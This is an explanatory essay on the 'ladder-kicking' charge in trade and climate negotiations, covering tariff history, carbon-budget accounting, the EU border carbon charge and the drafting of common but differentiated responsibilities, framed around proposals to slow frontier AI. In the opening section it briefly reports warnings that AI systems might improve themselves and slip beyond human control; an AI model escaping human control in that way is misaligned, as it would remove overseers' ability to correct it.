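# The "kicking away the ladder" charge in climate negotiations, and whether differentiated responsibilities could answer it for AI slowdowns

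## What the ladder-kicking charge claims

The ladder-kicking charge is that those who rose by some means now want to forbid it to those still rising. Developing countries have made it against limits on greenhouse gas emissions since about 1990, and in 2026 several governments voiced a similar suspicion about proposals to slow down artificial intelligence. On 23 September 2026, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, Pakistan's deputy prime minister and foreign minister, told the United Nations Security Council that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Pakistan takes the calls for a slower pace seriously but fears that a few countries or companies would use it to control access to the technology. According to Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026),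 Dar argued that if a few set the pace while restrictions hold the others back, existing divides will widen and a safety agenda could turn into a strategy of exclusion.

An AI slowdown is any agreed or imposed limit, from pacing to a full halt, on how fast companies develop frontier AI, the most capable AI models at a given time. A few companies build these models, mostly in the United States and China. Part of the industry had just asked for a slowdown. In mid-September Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, urged developers to slow down because the models' abilities were advancing faster than safeguards and governance could keep up, as White explains in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) describes warnings around the Council meeting that such systems might soon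 improve themselves and slip beyond human control. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio warned the Council of three threats: catastrophic misuse, loss of control and concentration of power. Dar's worry is close to the last of these, so a badly designed slowdown could cause one of the harms that its own backers fear.

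A similar complaint had already arisen over a proposed treaty on forests. In 1991 Malaysia's prime minister, Mahathir Mohamad, threatened to stay away from the next year's Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, where governments were to discuss environment and development. Multinational Monitor's *Deforesting Malaysia* (1991) reported that he feared Western environmentalists would use the summit to put pressure on "weak" Third World countries. Malaysia's negotiator, Ting Wen Lian, thought it "totally unfair" that the rich and powerful could push developing countries into a corner just because they wanted something. According to India Environment Portal's *It really riles me to see developing countries pushed into a corner*, in pressing developing countries President George Bush was drawing attention away from American energy policy, and the Europeans were appeasing their environmental lobby. In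 the climate talks, developing countries made the same complaint about coal and oil.

### A ladder made of tariffs

The image comes from an argument about trade. In *The National System of Political Economy* (1841), the German economist Friedrich List called it a common trick that anyone who has reached the summit of greatness "kicks away the ladder by which he has climbed up", so that nobody can follow. He was describing Britain, which by his account had grown rich by importing raw materials, exporting manufactures, and keeping the colonies as a market for its own factories. In Adam Smith's day, List argued, British statesmen began to hide this policy behind the language of universal free trade so that foreigners would not copy it.

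List also tells how the British statesman George Canning went to Paris to recommend lower tariffs to the French minister Villèle. According to List, Villèle replied that foreign competition suited England because its industry was so far advanced, and that France would gladly follow England's example once its own factories had developed. Villèle's answer is better than List's own in one respect, because it holds even if Canning was sincere.

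The Cambridge economist Ha-Joon Chang revived the phrase in a 2002 book criticizing the advice that rich countries and international lenders were giving poor ones: free trade, open investment and strict patent law. In *Kicking Away the Ladder*, an article summarizing the book, Chang (2002) argues that hardly any of the rich countries had followed this advice when they were poor. FPIF's *Kicking Away the Ladder*, a longer paper Chang wrote for the think tank Foreign Policy in Focus, gives the figures. Britain's average tariff on manufactured goods was still 45 to 55% in 1820, some two generations into its Industrial Revolution, and had fallen to zero by 1875. The American average was 35 to 45% in 1820 and 44% in 1913, and had fallen to 14% by 1950, when American industry was unrivalled. Switzerland had no patent law until 1907, which let its chemical firms copy German ideas.

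The table has exceptions. Swiss and Dutch tariffs were low for most of the nineteenth century, which Chang attributes to both countries already being near the technological frontier, and German tariffs were lower than their reputation suggests. But the Americans, at least, seem to have used protection deliberately. Chang quotes President Ulysses Grant's prediction that the United States would also adopt free trade within 200 years, once it had gained all it could from protection.

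The trade historian Douglas Irwin (2004), in a review of *Kicking Away the Ladder*, thinks Chang never shows that the tariffs rich countries used made them rich. The United States began with high literacy, widespread land ownership, secure property and a large internal market, and Irwin argues that even very inefficient trade policies could not have stopped it from growing. Chang also looks only at countries that succeeded. Irwin compares this to a doctor who finds that some long-lived people smoked but never checks how many short-lived people did. Irwin also cites work by Stephen Broadberry showing that the United States overtook Britain in income per head largely by raising productivity in services, and it is not obvious how tariffs on manufactures would have helped with that.

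*Did Tariffs Make American Manufacturing Great?* (Klein and Meissner, 2024) later tested the American case more directly by matching product-level tariffs to census data on industries in each state between 1870 and 1909. Because industries lobby for tariffs, a tariff may reflect an industry's condition as well as shape it. The study therefore used duties that Congress had fixed as a sum per unit, which became heavier as a percentage when the foreign price of a good fell, without a new vote. Higher tariffs went with more firms, more workers and more output, but with lower output per worker, probably because protection drew in smaller and less productive firms. NBER's summary of the work, *Tariffs and US Labor Productivity* (2025), notes a possible exception in about two dozen advanced industries of the time, where the estimates lean the other way but are imprecise.

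There is also good evidence for the other side. During the Napoleonic Wars, some regions of the French Empire happened to be much better shielded from British trade than others. Juhász (2018), in *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption*, found that the shielded regions built up more mechanised cotton spinning, and that the head start still showed in their industrial output per person decades later, though not beyond the second half of the nineteenth century. Juhász told the American Economic Association that the argument works only for countries behind the technological frontier, and that know-how now crosses borders far more easily than it did then.

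Protection has helped some latecomers, but it probably did little for American manufacturing as a whole in the late nineteenth century. Chang therefore has a good case that the rich countries are hypocrites, but a weaker one that they are taking away something of great value.

### The argument in four steps

The charge has the same shape whether its subject is tariffs, coal or computing. Let M be some means of growing rich or powerful. Then:

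1. The rich countries rose by M.
2. A new rule would limit M for everyone.
3. The poorer countries have no equally good means of rising.
4. The backers of the rule know this, or want it.

The first three steps make up the effect version of the charge: the limit would in fact hold poorer countries back. Adding the fourth gives the motive version, on which the backers intend that result. (Knowing and wanting are different things, of course. A government that foresees the harm and shrugs is guilty of less than List alleged against Pitt, though a poor country may not much care about the distinction.)

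Any of the steps can fail. Irwin's doubts about what tariffs achieved apply to step 1, but Irwin also disputes step 2. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the main post-war trade treaty, has an article that allows governments to protect chosen industries for the sake of development. Many did so in the 1950s and 1960s, and many have since stopped because the results disappointed them. If that is right, nobody kicked the ladder away, because these countries were free to use protection and chose to give it up. Chang's evidence for step 3 is that income per head in developing countries grew by 3% a year from 1960 to 1980 and by half that over the next two decades, when they were under pressure to liberalise. But this is another correlation, and Irwin can answer that China and India did better after they opened up.

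Now let M be the burning of coal, oil and gas. Today's rich countries burned a great deal of all three as they grew rich. This case differs from List's because carbon dioxide, the main greenhouse gas that people emit, accumulates in the air. Oceans and plants take up roughly half of each year's emissions, but much of the rest stays in the air for centuries. The warming it causes therefore depends mainly on the total that people have emitted since industry began, and much less on emissions in any one year. For any chosen limit on warming, only a limited amount can still be emitted (the carbon budget), and the part that Britain or the United States used in 1900 is no longer available to any country. Tariffs don't use up a shared supply in this way, so Britain's tariffs in 1820 left Prussia just as free to set its own.

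The reason for the limit is different too. Free traders told poorer countries that protection was bad for *them*, and a country can decline advice about its own good, as Villèle did. The case against emissions is that each country's emissions harm all the others. A government cannot dismiss that by pointing to the hypocrisy of whoever says it, least of all if its own coast is at risk. The effect version also needs some care, because a limit might reduce a poor country's growth and still leave it better off once the avoided damage is counted. Still, the harm does not settle who should stop first or who should pay. Step 3 also remains open, since it depends on whether clean energy can now do for a poor country what coal did for a rich one.

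Governments argue over these issues under the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), a treaty opened for signature at Rio in 1992 and joined by nearly every state. Its members meet once a year as the Conference of the Parties (COP). Because they have never agreed on rules for voting on matters of substance, they decide by consensus, which gives a determined bloc considerable power. The largest bloc is the Group of 77, which 77 developing countries founded in 1964. It now has more than 130 members and negotiates together with China as "the G77 and China". Its members include both oil exporters and island states that rising seas may submerge, so the charge is not necessarily the settled view of the Global South, a loose name for the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania. The climate talks' main answer to the charge is the principle of common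 but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR), which holds that all states must act on a shared problem, but not equally.

### Effect without motive, and motive without effect

People who make the charge tend to conflate the two versions. List does so in a single sentence, where the climber kicks the ladder away *in order to* keep others down. Dar was more careful and predicted only a conditional effect, saying in the speech that a safety agenda *could turn into* a strategy of exclusion.

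Chang's article begins with people who sincerely recommend free trade to poor countries because they have learned a false history in which it made everyone rich. Chang thinks these people are doing harm. A few pages later, having shown that the rich countries did not follow their own recipe, Chang says we "can only conclude" that those countries are trying to kick away the ladder. But they could instead be mistaken about their past, like the people described at the start of the article. A gap between what a country did and what it now recommends is some evidence of a bad motive, but ignorance explains the gap about as well, so the backers of an unfair limit may be honest.

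There is sometimes direct evidence of a motive to hold back competitors. Richard Cobden, who led the campaign against the Corn Laws (Britain's tariffs on imported grain), wrote that factories would probably not have arisen in America and Germany if expensive food had not handicapped British manufacturers. Chang, following the economic historian Charles Kindleberger, interprets the repeal of 1846 as an attempt to halt industrialisation on the Continent by buying its grain. If that is right, Britain meant to hold back its competitors, but Germany and the United States industrialised anyway.

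A self-serving backer may also propose something fair. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, that commercial racing makes the dangers of AI worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when he asked for a slower one. Karpf adds in a newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), that Amodei's moral concern and self-interest cannot be reconciled. Even if all of this is true, a rule that slowed the leading companies and left everyone else free to use and build on existing models might still be fair to Pakistan, including if Anthropic benefited from it.

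It matters which version a government holds, because an answer to one does not answer the other. A government that fears the effect needs different terms, such as more time, an exemption, money, or access to a substitute for M. Each is a way of making step 3 false. Assurances of good faith don't help, since a sincere limit binds just as tightly as a cynical one. A government that suspects the motive needs evidence about the people proposing the limit, such as whether they have bound themselves first, at real sacrifice, and whether outsiders can check. Karpf asks for something like this in objecting that independent monitoring of AI companies will achieve little without the threat of serious government penalties, which is what makes bank supervision work. Dar asks for a share in the decision, which "cannot rest with a handful of companies or capitals".

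A government that believes rich countries want to hold its country back may see an offer of money as payment for staying behind. A broken promise of money is worse, because the country is still held back and the government has new evidence for its suspicion.

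## Whether emissions limits block growth

Testing the effect version of the charge against emissions limits requires knowing how much each country may still emit. In 1991, two Indian environmentalists showed how much the answer depends on the method of counting.

### Equal shares of the air

The World Resources Institute (WRI), a research organisation in Washington, ranked countries by their 1987 greenhouse gas emissions. Brazil, China and India were in the top five, along with the United States and the Soviet Union. Anil Agarwal and Sunita Narain of the Centre for Science and Environment in Delhi replied in *Global Warming in an Unequal World*, subtitled *A Case of Environmental Colonialism*. They objected mainly to how WRI accounted for the gases that oceans, plants and chemical reactions remove from the air. To count only the gases that stayed in the atmosphere, WRI subtracted the same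 percentage from every country's emissions. A country that emitted ten times as much as another therefore received ten times as much credit for natural absorption.

Agarwal and Narain instead divided nature's absorbing capacity among countries in proportion to population. Suppose two countries with equal populations emit 9 tonnes and 1 tonne, and nature absorbs 5 of the 10. WRI's method makes the second country responsible for half a tonne of what remains. Under equal shares, each country is allotted 2.5 tonnes of absorption, which more than covers the second country's 1 tonne, so it is responsible for nothing. When Agarwal and Narain applied this method to the real figures, India and China, with more than a third of the world's people, had almost no excess emissions, and the American share of the total grew. They also disputed WRI's estimates of deforestation.

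WRI got the physics right, since a tonne emitted in India warms the planet as much as a tonne emitted in Ohio. But its rule for sharing out the absorption was a moral choice that looked like accounting, and Agarwal and Narain were right to object. Their own rule has a technical weakness because it treats the amount nature absorbs each year as fixed. Oceans and plants take up more carbon dioxide because the air holds more of it, and they would take up less if emissions fell. Later versions of the argument therefore divide the carbon budget instead.

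In his 1993 essay "Subsistence Emissions and Luxury Emissions", the philosopher Henry Shue argued that a fair rule cannot treat people who emit in order to eat the same as people who emit in order to drive a sports car. In an earlier essay, he compared this to a family in an emergency, which pawns its jewellery before it sells its blankets. He argued that poor countries should not have to give up necessities so that rich ones can keep luxuries.

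This distinction applies to people, though, and only roughly to countries. Beynon, Wickstead and Veale (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of Greenhouse Gas Emissions by Developed and Developing Countries*, cite an Oxfam estimate that the richest tenth of humanity, some of whom live in poor countries, caused 48% of carbon dioxide emissions in 2023 and the poorest half 8.4%. A government that speaks for many poor people may also be protecting its rich ones, as Greenpeace India accused the Indian government of doing in 2007. Shue later acknowledged a further limit to his argument. Poor people need energy, and if they can get it without emissions at no extra cost, they lose their claim to emit.

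### A worked example

The usual formula for equal shares has two lines:

- fair share = total carbon budget × the country's share of world population over the period
- carbon debt = what the country has emitted − its fair share

The total budget is what people have already emitted plus what remains. According to Beynon and colleagues, countries emitted about 1,800 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and industry between 1850 and the end of 2024. The world has added about 75 billion since. CSIRO's *Global carbon budget* (2026), which summarises the newest annual count by the Global Carbon Project, puts the remainder at 150 billion tonnes for an even chance of keeping warming below 1.5°C. The total budget is therefore a little over 2,000 billion tonnes.

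For population, the fairest measure is probably person-years, which count everyone who lived in the period for as long as they lived. Americans account for roughly 5% of the person-years since 1850, Indians for 16%, and the people of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, a low-income country, for about 0.8%. The Guardian's *Historical cumulative fossil CO2 emissions since 1850* (2026) gives American emissions as 435 billion tonnes and Indian emissions as 66 billion. Congo's are well below 1 billion. In billions of tonnes, and with the budget rounded to 2,000, the result is:

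| Country | Fair share | Emitted | Carbon debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 100 | 435 | 335 |
| India | 320 | 66 | −254 |
| DR Congo | 16 | under 1 | about −16 |

A negative debt is an unused share. India's is larger than the 150 billion tonnes left for the entire world, so nobody can now grant the unused shares as permission to emit. If the rich countries owe something, they will have to provide most of it in another form, such as money, technology or the removal of carbon from the air.

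These numbers change considerably with the start date. One might hold a country responsible only for what it emitted after 1990, when the United Nations' panel of climate scientists published its first report and ignorance became a weaker excuse. By Beynon and colleagues' count, the American share of fossil emissions then falls from 24.2% to 18.6%, and the Indian share rises from 3.7% to 5.4%. With these shares, the same formula cuts the American debt to about 135 billion tonnes and India's unused share to about 160 billion, which is still more than the entire remaining carbon budget.

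WRI left out the oldest emissions on the grounds that carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for only about a hundred years, according to India Environment Portal's *Sharing the air*. Carbon Brief's *Revealed* (2023) explains that this is misleading because, although individual molecules come and go, the rise in concentration they cause is essentially permanent on human timescales. A government that wants to discount emissions from Victorian coal therefore needs a moral argument, such as that the Victorians did not know their emissions would warm the climate, or that countries that industrialise later inherit better machines.

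Consumption accounting, which assigns emissions to the country that buys the goods, makes less difference. Under it, the emissions from making a kettle in China for a British shopper count as British. Beynon and colleagues report that this would add at most 2 or 3 percentage points to the developed countries' share. The data go back only to about 1990, but a longer series might not raise that share much, because Britain and Germany were once major exporters of manufactured goods, as China is now. In 1890, making goods for export took 19% of Great Britain's energy use.

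Reassigning colonial-era emissions greatly changes the totals for a few countries. Carbon Brief assigned all emissions under foreign rule, including those from forest clearance, to the ruling power. Britain's total rose from 76 to 130 billion tonnes, the Netherlands' nearly tripled (mostly because of Indonesian forests), and India's fell by 15%. But most colonies became independent before fossil fuel use rose sharply. When Beynon and colleagues applied the same method to fossil emissions alone, the share attributed to the 42 countries that the climate convention lists as industrialised rose only from 62% to 63%. Beynon and colleagues also think it would be unreasonable to assign colonial powers all the responsibility, as Carbon Brief concedes.

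Land clearing matters more than either. Counting all greenhouse gases, including those from land use, reduces the industrialised countries' share of emissions since 1850 to about half. The low-income countries' share rises from 0.6% to 2 or 3%, and Congo, which has lost a lot of forest, would appear more responsible than it does in the table. On this measure, the broadest, the developing countries' cumulative emissions have already caught up with those of the industrialised countries. Brazil, which proposed in 1997 to share out cuts by historical responsibility, had once expected this to be far off. In *Sharing the air*, a Brazilian study puts the date in the early 22nd century, counting from the Industrial Revolution.

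People do seem to exaggerate step 1 of the charge. Beynon asked dozens of colleagues and contacts, some of them climate negotiators, to guess what share of greenhouse gases since 1850 came from the 23 rich countries that must provide climate finance. Nearly all said at least 60%, and most said more than 75%. The actual share is 36 to 39%. Even so, the industrialised countries as a whole emitted about half of the gases and have 17% of today's population. Jason Hickel, an economic anthropologist, calculated in 2020 that these countries had caused 90% of the *excess* over equal shares of a safe total. This figure is much higher because a country can have a modest share of all emissions and a very large share of the excess.

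### Net zero on one date

The same arithmetic explains a dispute before the 2021 climate conference in Glasgow. Rich countries were pressing every country to reach net zero by mid-century, which means emitting no more than it removes. The Like-Minded Developing Countries, a negotiating group of about two dozen states that includes China, India, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, objected that a single deadline would worsen existing inequities and go against the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty. They demanded that rich countries decarbonise fully within the decade.

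A common end date applies WRI's old rule to future emissions, dividing the remaining budget in proportion to what each country emits now. CSIRO's figures for 2026 imply annual fossil emissions of about 14 tonnes per American and 2 tonnes per Indian. If both fell in a straight line to zero by 2050, each American would emit another 170 tonnes or so, and each Indian about 25.

The group objected to the date. India announced at Glasgow that it would reach net zero by 2070, and China had already said 2060. The group's own demand would not have solved the problem either, because several of its members are large emitters with rising emissions, and some of them sell oil.

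### Growing inside a fair share

An equal share may still be too small to allow growth. Hale, Halling and colleagues (2026) tested this for 162 countries in *Climate Fairness and Growth*. They began with a version of the formula above, but discounted past emissions by 2% a year, partly because older carbon has had time to decay and partly because latecomers can use more efficient technology. At that rate, a tonne from 1900 counts less than a tenth as much as one from 2022. All overspending countries together then owe 282 billion tonnes, less than the United States alone owes in the table above.

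They then estimated how closely emissions per head had followed income per head since 1950 in each of five groups of countries. In the advanced economies, a 10% rise in income went with an 8.6% rise in emissions at the start of the period and a rise of less than 4% at the end. In most of the other groups the link grew stronger over time, probably because these countries were moving from farming into manufacturing. Finally, they assumed that every poorer country would grow at a constant rate and reach the advanced economies' 2022 average income in 2050, and added up the emissions this growth would produce.

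All the low-income countries could reach the target with room to spare in their shares, while most of the richer developing countries had already used theirs up. Among the countries in between, many in Africa, Central and South Asia and South America could reach the target within their shares, but many in the Middle East, Eastern Europe and East Asia could not. India could reach it only if its growth became as clean as that of the advanced economies. Worldwide, the unused parts of some countries' shares covered just 17% of what the others lacked. That rose to 38% if every country switched at once to the advanced economies' pattern, which Hale and colleagues call implausible.

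The study's budget of 500 billion tonnes for 1.5°C is too generous, since by CSIRO's figures that is now roughly what remains for 1.7°C. Its growth target, however, is extremely demanding. A country with an income of $1,000 a head would have to grow by more than 14% a year for 28 years, which no country has ever done. When Hale and colleagues lowered the target by about a third, unused shares covered more of the gap, but still only 22%, or 43% with the cleaner pattern, so the target does not fully explain the shortage. The choice of temperature matters far more. With the budget for an even chance of staying below 2°C, unused shares cover 82% of the gap on present patterns and 157% with the cleaner one.

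The "cleaner pattern" also describes past growth, that of advanced economies between 1950 and 2022. They grew mostly on coal, oil and gas, and part of the improvement came from their shift into services. A country that builds its first power stations in 2026 has options that none of them had. The study therefore makes a good case that middle-income countries cannot catch up within fair shares by growing as others grew, but it does not settle step 3 of the charge, that they have no equally good means of rising.

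### The price of another path

For electricity, step 3 has become much weaker. The International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA) found that 91% of the large renewable projects completed in 2024 produced power more cheaply than the cheapest new fossil alternative. Solar power cost an average of 4.3 US cents per kilowatt-hour, and onshore wind cost 3.4. Supplying solar power after sunset is also less of an obstacle than it was. In late 2025, the energy think tank Ember calculated that using batteries to shift half of a day's solar output to the night would bring the total cost of that solar power to about 7.6 cents per kilowatt-hour.

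Pakistan shows how quickly a developing country can adopt solar power. It imported about 17 gigawatts of solar panels in 2024, nearly all from China, because households and factories were tired of expensive and unreliable grid power. No treaty required them to switch. People who cannot afford panels now bear a larger share of the grid's fixed costs, because fewer customers are left to pay them.

But these prices are averages, and a poor country often cannot get them. Nearly all the cost of a solar farm comes at the start, whereas much of the cost of gas power is fuel, bought over the life of the plant. Expensive borrowing therefore raises the cost of solar power more. IRENA assumes that investors in renewable power want a return of 3.8% in Europe and 12% in Africa. Repaying the same sum over 25 years costs about twice as much a year at 12% as at 3.8%. An African country may have better sunshine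 than Germany and still find gas cheaper, because lenders charge more when they fear devaluation or a state utility that does not pay its bills.

Some industries have no cheap way to avoid emissions. Most steelmakers use coal to strip the oxygen from iron ore as well as for heat. Hydrogen can also remove the oxygen, but it costs more. Rich countries can melt down old cars and bridges in electric furnaces, but a country that is still industrialising has little scrap. Fertiliser plants make ammonia from natural gas. Making cement releases carbon dioxide from limestone, whatever fuel heats the kiln. Batteries can supply a grid overnight but not through three cloudy weeks in the monsoon, so a grid without much hydropower still needs some plants that can run at any time. Rich countries built their roads and cities with steel and cement before anyone charged for carbon emissions.

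The global record is mixed. According to CSIRO, 40 economies cut their fossil emissions significantly while growing between 2016 and 2025, up from 22 in the previous decade. Those 40 economies produce about a quarter of the world's fossil emissions. But cutting emissions from a high level is different from building an economy without them. India's fossil emissions are on course to rise by 4.4% in 2026, partly as a rebound from a slow year.

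A cap on emissions would hardly constrain the poorest countries. The Center for Global Development, a think tank in Washington, projected emissions to 2035 for the 64 countries that qualify for the World Bank's cheapest loans. It found that their emissions would remain very low for decades even if they grew fast and did nothing to limit them. This fits Hale and colleagues' finding that every low-income country has room to emit more. A fair limit would therefore bind India or Indonesia long before it bound Malawi. Poorer countries now complain most about other kinds of measures, which can affect Malawi too.

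### The border charge

The best-known carbon charge on imports is the European Union's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism. European factories must hold a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit, and the permits have a market price. If European steel bears this cost and imported steel does not, production may move abroad, along with its emissions. The EU used to prevent this by giving its heavy industry most of the permits free. It is now withdrawing the free permits in stages and charging importers instead.

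The EU's carbon border charge covers cement, iron and steel, aluminium, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity. From October 2023 importers only had to report emissions, and since January 2026 they have owed money. Suppose that making a tonne of steel releases 2.5 tonnes of carbon dioxide, that European plants get free permits for 1.5 tonnes, and that a permit costs €80 per tonne of carbon dioxide. Under the original schedule, European plants keep 97.5% of their free permits in 2026, and the importer gets a matching deduction. The importer therefore owes for 2.5 − 1.46 = 1.04 tonnes, or about €83 per tonne of steel. By 2034 the free permits are gone and the importer owes €200. The importer may deduct any carbon price the producer has paid at home.

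Estimates of the damage depend on their assumptions. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, calculated in 2021 that a charge of $44 a tonne would lower incomes in developing countries by $5.9 billion but raise them in developed countries by $2.5 billion, while reducing global emissions by only 0.1%. In 2023 the African Climate Foundation and the London School of Economics estimated that Africa would lose about 0.9% of its income, but they assumed a charge of €87 on all goods, and the EU covers far fewer. So far the harm is small for developing countries as a group and concentrated in those that sell a lot of metal or fertiliser to Europe.

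The EU replies that it treats foreign producers the same as its own, and that any government can keep the money by putting its own price on carbon. Some have started to do this. Turkey, for example, a large exporter of steel to Europe, passed a law for a carbon market in 2025. The EU's reply is partly fair, but developing countries object to equal treatment itself. The charge is the same whether a country has burned coal for two centuries or has barely started. The poorest countries are not exempt, and Europe keeps the revenue. Returning that revenue to the exporting countries would preserve the incentive to cut emissions and remove most of the suspicion that the EU is protecting its steelworks.

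The dispute has moved into the climate talks. In 2024 China, on behalf of Brazil, South Africa, India and itself, asked for "unilateral" trade measures to be put on the agenda of the Baku conference, while the EU argued that trade rules belong to the World Trade Organization. The next conference, in Belém, Brazil, in November 2025, repeated the long-standing wording that climate measures should not be a disguised restriction on trade. It also agreed to hold a series of dialogues on the subject, but the EU kept its carbon border charge.

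### Money for gas

Rich countries have also restricted which energy projects they will finance. The World Bank stopped financing most oil and gas extraction after 2019. At Glasgow, more than thirty governments promised to end new public finance for most fossil fuel projects abroad by the end of 2022. China had said earlier that autumn that it would build no new coal plants abroad. Yemi Osinbajo, then Nigeria's vice president, wrote that such bans would crush African growth because gas was the obvious way to replace charcoal in kitchens and back up solar power. Hale and colleagues quote NJ Ayuk of the African Energy Chamber, an industry group, who accepts a zero-carbon future, but only once Africa has profited from its energy resources as other continents did from theirs.

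The Center for Global Development in Washington similarly argues that pressing poor countries to give up gas power for solar or wind does little for the climate compared with closing coal plants in richer countries. It says that cutting emissions where they are high would be more efficient and more just. I find it hard to see a good answer to this argument in the case of the poorest countries.

The lenders' own conduct made matters worse. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, European governments looked for gas to replace Russian supplies, and Germany's chancellor, Olaf Scholz, travelled to Senegal to discuss its gas fields. The G7, a group of large, rich democracies, then declared that public investment in gas could be appropriate as a temporary response. Senegal's government could reasonably conclude that rich countries found African gas acceptable when it was meant for Europe.

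Still, gas is a less dependable route to growth than its advocates suggest. In the same year, European buyers outbid Pakistan and Bangladesh for shipments of liquefied gas, and both countries had blackouts. A plant that runs on imported fuel leaves a poor country exposed to the next such crisis, and a plant built to last 40 years may become a burden if solar power and batteries keep getting cheaper. These risks are good reasons for a country to hesitate over gas, but weaker reasons for a foreign lender to decide for it.

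### The small islands' reply

Some poorer countries want stricter limits. For low-lying island states, warming itself blocks development. Hilda Heine, the president of the Marshall Islands, has said that the plan to raise just two of the country's communities above the water will cost billions of dollars, and she would like the big emitters to contribute. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said at Glasgow that two degrees of warming was a death sentence for the people of island states such as Antigua and Barbuda and the Maldives.

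The islands' reply does not refute the effect version of the charge for India, because a limit can protect the Marshall Islands and still slow an Indian steelworks. But it does mean that giving India more room to emit would harm other poor countries. In Hale and colleagues' calculations, poor countries can catch up with rich ones within the world's carbon budget only if clean technology spreads everywhere at once and the limit rises from 1.5°C to 2°C, the increase Mottley was speaking against.

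## The principle agreed at Rio: wording, grounds and legal force

The Marshall Islands want a limit that covers every large emitter, and India wants one that leaves it room to grow. The principle of common but differentiated responsibilities offers something to both. The limit applies to every state, but states can differ in how much they must do, when they must do it and whether they must pay for it themselves.

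The principle mainly addresses step 3 of the ladder-kicking charge, because a lighter duty or outside money can leave a poorer country a good way to develop. It can do less about suspicions of bad motives, although a government that accepts the heavier burden gives some evidence of good faith.

### From Founex to Rio

In June 1971, 27 experts met at Founex, a village near Geneva, to prepare for the United Nations' first large conference on the environment. Many developing countries were wary of it because they saw pollution as a problem of the rich. The experts wrote that poor countries' worst environmental problems, such as dirty water and bad housing, came from poverty, and that development would cure them. They also warned that rich countries might use environmental standards as a new kind of protectionism. Developing countries now say much the same about Europe's carbon border charge.

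In the declaration of the 1972 Stockholm conference, governments recognised that environmental safeguards bring extra costs for developing countries, which might need additional technical and financial help. They also accepted that standards suited to the most advanced countries could be inappropriate elsewhere and carry an unwarranted social cost, as Roeben and Amakoromo point out in *Responsibility, Solidarity and their Connections in International law*. Both passages were based on the needs of developing countries and did not blame rich countries for the damage.

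The phrase was in use by 1990, when ministers at a climate conference in Geneva declared that equity and "common but differentiated responsibility" should be the basis of any global response, according to *Differentiation in the Emerging Climate Regime* (Rajamani 2013). In 1992 it appeared in both the UNFCCC, which negotiators adopted in New York on 9 May, and the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, a non-binding list of 27 principles that governments adopted at Rio on 14 June.

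### Two versions of one phrase

Under Principle 7 of the Rio Declaration, states have common but differentiated responsibilities "in view of the different contributions to global environmental degradation". In the next sentence, the developed countries acknowledge a responsibility of their own, because of the pressures their societies place on the environment and the technology and money they command. The principle therefore includes two grounds, having caused the problem and being able to pay, but attaches only the first to the phrase "common but differentiated responsibilities". The legal scholar Christopher Stone, whom Roeben and Amakoromo cite, noticed that developed countries acknowledged the pressures they "place" on the environment, in the present tense. He thought the sentence would become controversial only if one read the verb as "placed".

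Article 3.1 of the UNFCCC is more guarded and does not mention anyone's contribution to the damage. The parties should protect the climate "on the basis of equity" and in line with their common but differentiated responsibilities "and respective capabilities". Accordingly, the developed countries "should take the lead". The word "responsibilities" can mean either blame or tasks. Article 3.1 rests on both blame and capability if it means blame, but only on capability if it means tasks.

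This was deliberate. Susan Biniaz, who negotiated the clause for the American government, told a meeting of lawyers in 2002 that the developed countries had disagreed among themselves. Some said they had been bad global citizens. Others asked how they could be responsible for something they had not known was harmful, and said they were going first only because they could afford to. The negotiators therefore wrote a text that both camps could defend. Biniaz did not think both could defend Principle 7. The United States (2024) later filed these remarks with the International Court of Justice. In the convention's preamble, the parties noted that the largest share of past emissions came from developed countries, but they drew no conclusion from it.

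American negotiators also sought to limit the legal effect of Article 3. At their urging, a footnote states that article titles, including "Principles", are only there to help the reader. An opening line was added to the article so that its principles merely "guide" the parties, and "Parties" replaced "States", which made it harder to argue that the principles applied outside the treaty.

At Rio the United States could not change the wording of the declaration, because the text was already settled and no other country would reopen it. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which reports on United Nations environmental talks, the American delegation instead put a written interpretation on the record. The delegation accepted that Principle 7 described a "special leadership role" for the developed countries, based on their wealth, expertise and capabilities. It rejected any reading that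 implied an international obligation or liability for the United States, or any reduction in the responsibilities of developing countries.

The first part of that rejection was meant to prevent claims for compensation. A government that accepts a duty because of its past emissions has partly accepted that it owes something to the people those emissions harmed. The second part was meant to stop developing countries from citing Principle 7 as a reason to do less. It is hard to reconcile with the word "differentiated", unless one thinks that all states have the same duty and rich countries choose to exceed it. On that view, rich countries' help to a poor country is a favour that a later government may withdraw.

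### Having caused it and being able to pay

The two grounds often point to the same countries, which is why an ambiguous text could work at all. They come apart when somebody has to divide a bill. Suppose that the world needs $100 billion a year to deal with climate change. One rule charges each country according to its share of fossil carbon dioxide emissions since 1850, and another according to its share of world income. A third rule also uses income, but ignores the first $10,000 per head on the grounds that people need it to live decently. The results, in billions of dollars, are roughly these:

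| Country | By past emissions | By income | By income above $10,000 a head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| China | 16 | 17 | 8 |
| DR Congo | under 0.1 | under 0.1 | 0 |

Congo owes almost nothing under any of the three rules. Singapore, which became rich recently and on a small territory, owes several times as much for being able to pay as for having caused the problem. By contrast, a country such as Ukraine, which has a long history of heavy industry and a low income, would owe roughly ten times as much under the first rule as under the second. China owes nearly the same amount under the first two rules, but about half as much under the third, which protects a basic income. If only emissions since 1990 are counted, China's bill under the first rule rises to about $23 billion.

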